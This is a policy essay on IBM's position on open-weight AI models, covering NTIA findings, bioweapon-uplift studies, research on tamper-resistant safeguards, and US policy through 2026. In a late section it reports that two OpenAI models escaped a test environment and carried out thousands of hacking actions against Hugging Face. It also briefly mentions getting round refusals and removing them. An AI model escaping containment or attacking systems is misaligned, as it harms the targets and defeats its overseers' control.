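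The NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of these risks. It agreed with IBM that the most effective remedy would often lie downstream of the weights. But it pointed out that restrictions on weights work only before a dangerous ability appears in an open model, since nobody can be sure of removing it later. The government might therefore have to act before anyone had misused such a model, which a rule on uses does not allow.

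In its 2025 submission, IBM simplifies the NTIA's position, saying that the agency affirmed the "value and safety" of open AI and concluded that "government should not restrict the availability of open model weights". IBM leaves out the recommendation's qualification, "at this time". The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and it declined to judge whether the benefits of open models exceeded their risks. The AI Alliance had been more careful in its response to the report, quoting the recommendation with both the qualification and the advice to monitor risks.

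### What IBM asked for in 2025

The omission matters because third-party audits were one of the NTIA's ways of finding out when to reconsider, and IBM asked for a federal AI law that did not mandate them. The NTIA had been willing to compel audits of powerful models. IBM instead suggested "voluntary impact assessments", bias testing and transparency about the results. This was a retreat from 2023, when Montgomery told the Senate that companies should have to assess high-risk systems.

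IBM also wanted federal law to override the growing number of state AI laws. It had asked for this since at least June 2023, when Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, also asked Congress to leave enforcement to expert agencies rather than private lawsuits. She thought existing common law could settle most questions of liability, but opposed giving AI the legal shield that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Daily Tribune (2025) reported IBM's principle that both the creators and the deployers of AI should be accountable. This principle does not resolve the difficulty SB 1047 ran into, which was how liable the publisher of an open model should be for harm done with a version that a stranger altered.

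The case against controlling weights relies on rules about uses to manage the risk, but by 2025 IBM was asking for rather weak ones. Assessments would be voluntary, and new duties would fill only the gaps in existing law. A single set of national rules, easier for companies to follow than fifty, would override state rules. Banks and hospitals would still face their usual regulators, but for uses those regulators do not cover, IBM proposed little beyond disclosure.

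IBM wanted future export controls to apply to hardware, not to weights or software. It suggested limiting how many GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, a target country could run together in one data centre or region. This would control the technology itself, so IBM did not object to all such controls. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, while anyone can send weights over the internet. But a country that cannot buy enough chips to train a powerful model can still download one.

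IBM answered that the United States gains influence when the world builds on American open models and loses it if restrictions slow their spread. By October 2026 the most capable downloadable models were Chinese, so American restrictions alone would now deny foreign users very little. This helps IBM's case against restrictions, but it also means that some of the influence IBM hoped the United States would gain has gone elsewhere.

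The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, after receiving advice from more than 10,000 people and organisations. The plan gave IBM most of what it wanted on open models. It encouraged open-source and open-weight AI, left the decision to publish weights with developers, and supported wider access to computing power for researchers and start-ups. Its proposals for tighter export controls focused on chips and chipmaking equipment. It also called for government testing of frontier models for national security risks, a small part of the monitoring that the NTIA had recommended. The plan did less on state laws than IBM had asked. It proposed two steps, neither of which would by itself override a state law: federal agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds, and the Federal Communications Commission would evaluate whether such rules interfere with its own duties.

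Congress did not override state AI laws either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on them from a budget bill, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. At the end of the year American developers could publish weights without a federal licence, as IBM wanted, but Congress had passed no general law on high-risk uses of AI.

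## The safety objection to open weights and IBM's reply

Critics of open weights worry most that developers lose control of a model once they release it. If a published model turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks, its developer cannot withdraw it, watch for misuse or stop users from removing its safeguards.

Withers (2024) made this argument in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Withers pointed out that a dangerous ability may be discovered only after release, when someone finds a new way to draw it out. People can also add abilities to a published model. A government could train one on its private collection of hacking tools and end up with something more dangerous than the developer ever tested. Withers did not call for a general ban. One option Withers described was to encourage the spread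 of models close to or slightly ahead of China's, and discourage publication of the most advanced, while the United States led.

Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* also warns of risks that nobody can undo after a model's release, and avoids the term "open source" for such models partly for that reason. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar argument. These critics object to open weights in general, not to IBM or the AI Alliance. Widder, West and Whittaker's criticism of corporate openness applies more closely to the Alliance, but it mainly concerns market power.

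The safety objection still applies to IBM because the company opposes limits on publishing weights. Rules on uses and other defences might not stop a small group from using a future model to kill thousands of people. Unless developers learn to build safeguards that survive release, keeping the weights private is the only control on the model itself that can take effect before harm occurs. Anyone who opposes all limits on publishing weights opposes that control, however dangerous the model. IBM does not go quite that far, since its 2025 submission allows that new rules may be needed one day.

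In a statement against New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models, the AI Alliance objected to making developers liable "for downstream uses they cannot control". Punishing a developer for what a stranger does is arguably unfair, but critics see the lack of control as a reason to be more careful about whether to release the weights.

### Do more examiners make a model safer?

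In its 2025 submission, IBM argued that when more people examine a model, they are more likely to find and fix its flaws. This argument draws on open-source software, where outsiders have found and fixed flaws in published code for decades. IBM also argued that open weights make new safety research possible, and that the evidence of added risk is too weak to act on.

The comparison holds for flaws that hurt a model's own users. A bank that runs an open model benefits when outsiders discover that the model is biased against some applicants, and the bank has good reason to switch to a corrected version. Researchers who have the weights can study a model's internal calculations as well as its answers, which Withers counts as a real benefit.

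The argument is weaker for repairs. A programmer can usually rewrite a faulty line of code, but nobody can find a fault by reading through billions of weights. Withers notes that even a well-understood weakness in a model is often hard to fix. Access to the weights also seems to help people design stronger attacks on a model, which helps both testers and criminals.

The comparison with ordinary software fails when the danger comes from something the model does well. When a company patches ordinary software, the people at risk want the patch and install it. If a model is dangerous because it is good at hacking, the developer can publish a weaker version, but attackers will keep the old one. Having more people examine the model may reveal the ability sooner, but it cannot remove the ability from copies attackers already have.

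### The two studies IBM cited

IBM told the government that leading AI models gave would-be biological attackers no advantage they could not get from Google. It cited an article from RAND, an American research organisation, about the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). In the study, 12 teams of three people each planned an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model each. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

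| Access | Teams | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and "LLM A" | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and "LLM B" | 4 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 64 per cent of the time. No team produced a plan good enough to carry out.

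Mouton and colleagues did not detect an effect, but with so few teams they could easily have missed a moderate one. Their figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models could have made the plans anything from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The researchers thought that differences between the teams mattered more than access to a model. They added that their participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, and that such attacks are hard to plan in any case.

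LLM A also refused many detailed questions, so its teams went back to the internet. An open-weight model with its refusals removed would not have refused them. But an extra team skilled at getting round refusals wrote the highest-scoring plan, and the researchers credited the team's reading of scientific papers rather than the model. Fewer experts scored that plan, so the comparison is rough.

The study is reasonable evidence that the models of summer 2023 gave little help with planning. It did not cover laboratory work or compare open models with closed ones, so it provides little evidence about marginal risk. IBM cited it in 2025 without mentioning how old the models were, although Mouton and colleagues had warned that the result could change as models improved.

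IBM's example of safety research was a technique for publishing a model that people cannot easily retrain for a harmful purpose. In *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), a simulated adversary repeatedly fine-tuned the model for the harmful task during training. The training method then adjusted the original weights to make that fine-tuning less effective while preserving the model's skill at a permitted task.

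Their test used short professional biographies in which "they" replaced "he" and "she". The permitted task was to identify each person's profession, and the "harmful" task, a stand-in for something worse, was to identify their gender. The researchers then acted as the adversary and tried 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings. They did about as well at the harmful task with the protected model as with a model whose weights were random. The protected model could still identify professions.

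The model was BERT-tiny, which has about 4.4 million weights. The smallest Granite 4.2 model has nearly 700 times as many. IBM wrote that the work was possible only because the researchers had "open model weights for cutting-edge models", but BERT-tiny was far from cutting-edge even in 2022. The study does show outsiders using public weights for safety research, which supports IBM's general point, but it doesn't show that the protection would work on a model capable enough to be worth misusing. The method also requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and have data on it, and Henderson and colleagues expected adversaries to overcome some protections. They wrote that unrestricted release "comes at some cost to safety", and offered their method as a way to reduce it.

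### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In Anthropic's own small trial, participants who used the model to plan how to acquire such a weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in the dispute, and the trial tested planning rather than laboratory work. Still, the trial makes the RAND result a poor guide to newer models.

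Newer research on durable safeguards also helps IBM's case. In August 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance*, in which they removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models never learned the material, so attackers had much less to recover. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text and lost no measurable skill at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. The method also suits narrow bodies of knowledge better than hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

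The lag between closed and open models determines how long governments have to prepare. In 2024 Withers thought rising costs and secrecy might lengthen it. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. California spent nearly eight months on SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it. A government that waits to act until a closed model shows a dangerous ability would therefore need to have its response ready beforehand.

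Keeping American weights private may not preserve the lag either. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract these abilities without access to a model's weights through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

### How small risks add up

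A short lag means that many similar models appear close together, which makes marginal risk awkward to use as a test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophic attack in any year is 1 per cent, and that a regulator forbids any release that would add a full percentage point. Five developers publish similar models one after another. Each model is slightly more useful to attackers than the last, but adds less risk because attackers already have the earlier ones.

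| Release | Chance before | Added by this release | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 0.8 points | 1.8% |
| Second | 1.8% | 0.6 points | 2.4% |
| Third | 2.4% | 0.5 points | 2.9% |
| Fourth | 2.9% | 0.4 points | 3.3% |
| Fifth | 3.3% | 0.3 points | 3.6% |

Every release passes the test, yet the yearly chance of an attack more than triples. The fifth developer could fairly complain that blocking its model alone would achieve very little. Blocking all five would have prevented an increase of 2.6 percentage points, but the regulator would have had to act before the first release and have authority over every developer. If the first three developers were foreign and outside its authority, the chance would still have risen by 1.9 points.

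### The July 2026 letter

American officials faced a similar problem in July 2026, after new Chinese open-weight models had greatly narrowed the gap with American AI within a few weeks, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The immediate dispute was over alleged distillation by Moonshot, the Chinese start-up behind the Kimi models, according to MLex's *US technology companies defend open-source AI models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, although the government had not yet written detailed standards for either. The government was also considering a ban on Chinese models, according to James's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

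OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open weights, but their positions differed. Anthropic's Amodei worried that developers cannot revoke or update weights after release. OpenAI, which has published an open model, warned about distillation and asked for a national framework. It did not explain how it would treat open weights, but its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thought scrutiny of open models could turn into regulatory capture, the charge IBM's Chris Padilla had made in 2023.

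On 24 July IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and 21 other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They admitted that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. IBM had conceded less in 2025, when it called the risks poorly defined. But the signatories opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail or be hacked without outsiders knowing. They asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warned against "premature restrictions".

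Waiting for demonstrated harm is risky because the weights are already public by then. *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) proposes putting the burden of proof on the developer and widening access in tiers as the developer demonstrates that the model is safe. This would reduce the chance of an irreversible mistake, but slow or overly strict tests could keep many harmless models closed. Much of the disagreement between IBM and its critics is about which of these errors is worse.

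OpenAI and Google were not on the first list of signatories but joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The August version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists about 270 organisations, including Amazon and Red Hat but not Anthropic or the AI Alliance. The closed developers gave up little by signing, since the letter did not commit anyone to publishing a model.

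Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a cybersecurity group separate from the AI Alliance. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists IBM and Red Hat, but not Meta, among the inaugural partners. IBM and Red Hat's contribution, Lightwell, supplies digitally signed patches for open-source software, so it addresses flaws that people can repair.

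The new group's main example was an attack on Hugging Face. Two of OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. Keeping weights private had not prevented the attack, and an open model helped to contain it. But an attacker could use GLM 5.2 just as freely, and closed developers could address the refusals by giving vetted defenders wider access.

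### What the US government has done since

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal vetting of advanced models, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August but did not publish it. It provides for a 30-day government review before release and applies only to closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Officials said they might include open models later, Mitchell reported.

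The exemption looks odd from a safety point of view, because a review before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. One possible justification is that open models were still less capable than the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption also goes beyond IBM's request for equal treatment of open and closed models.

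A voluntary American scheme was unlikely to have much effect on Chinese developers. By mid-October the government had not added any Chinese open-weight company to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms, in response to the distillation allegations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described a narrower response that included bans on government purchases and support for American alternatives. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported that the department issued an interim rule in November to close a loophole in its controls on AI chips. IBM had likewise wanted export controls to cover hardware rather than weights.

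The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, often in ways that are hard to track. It compared these models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well. The committee recommended building a competitive American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running and penalising illicit extraction from American ones. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). American developers still needed no federal licence to publish weights, and much of the argument in Washington was now about whether Americans should use Chinese models.
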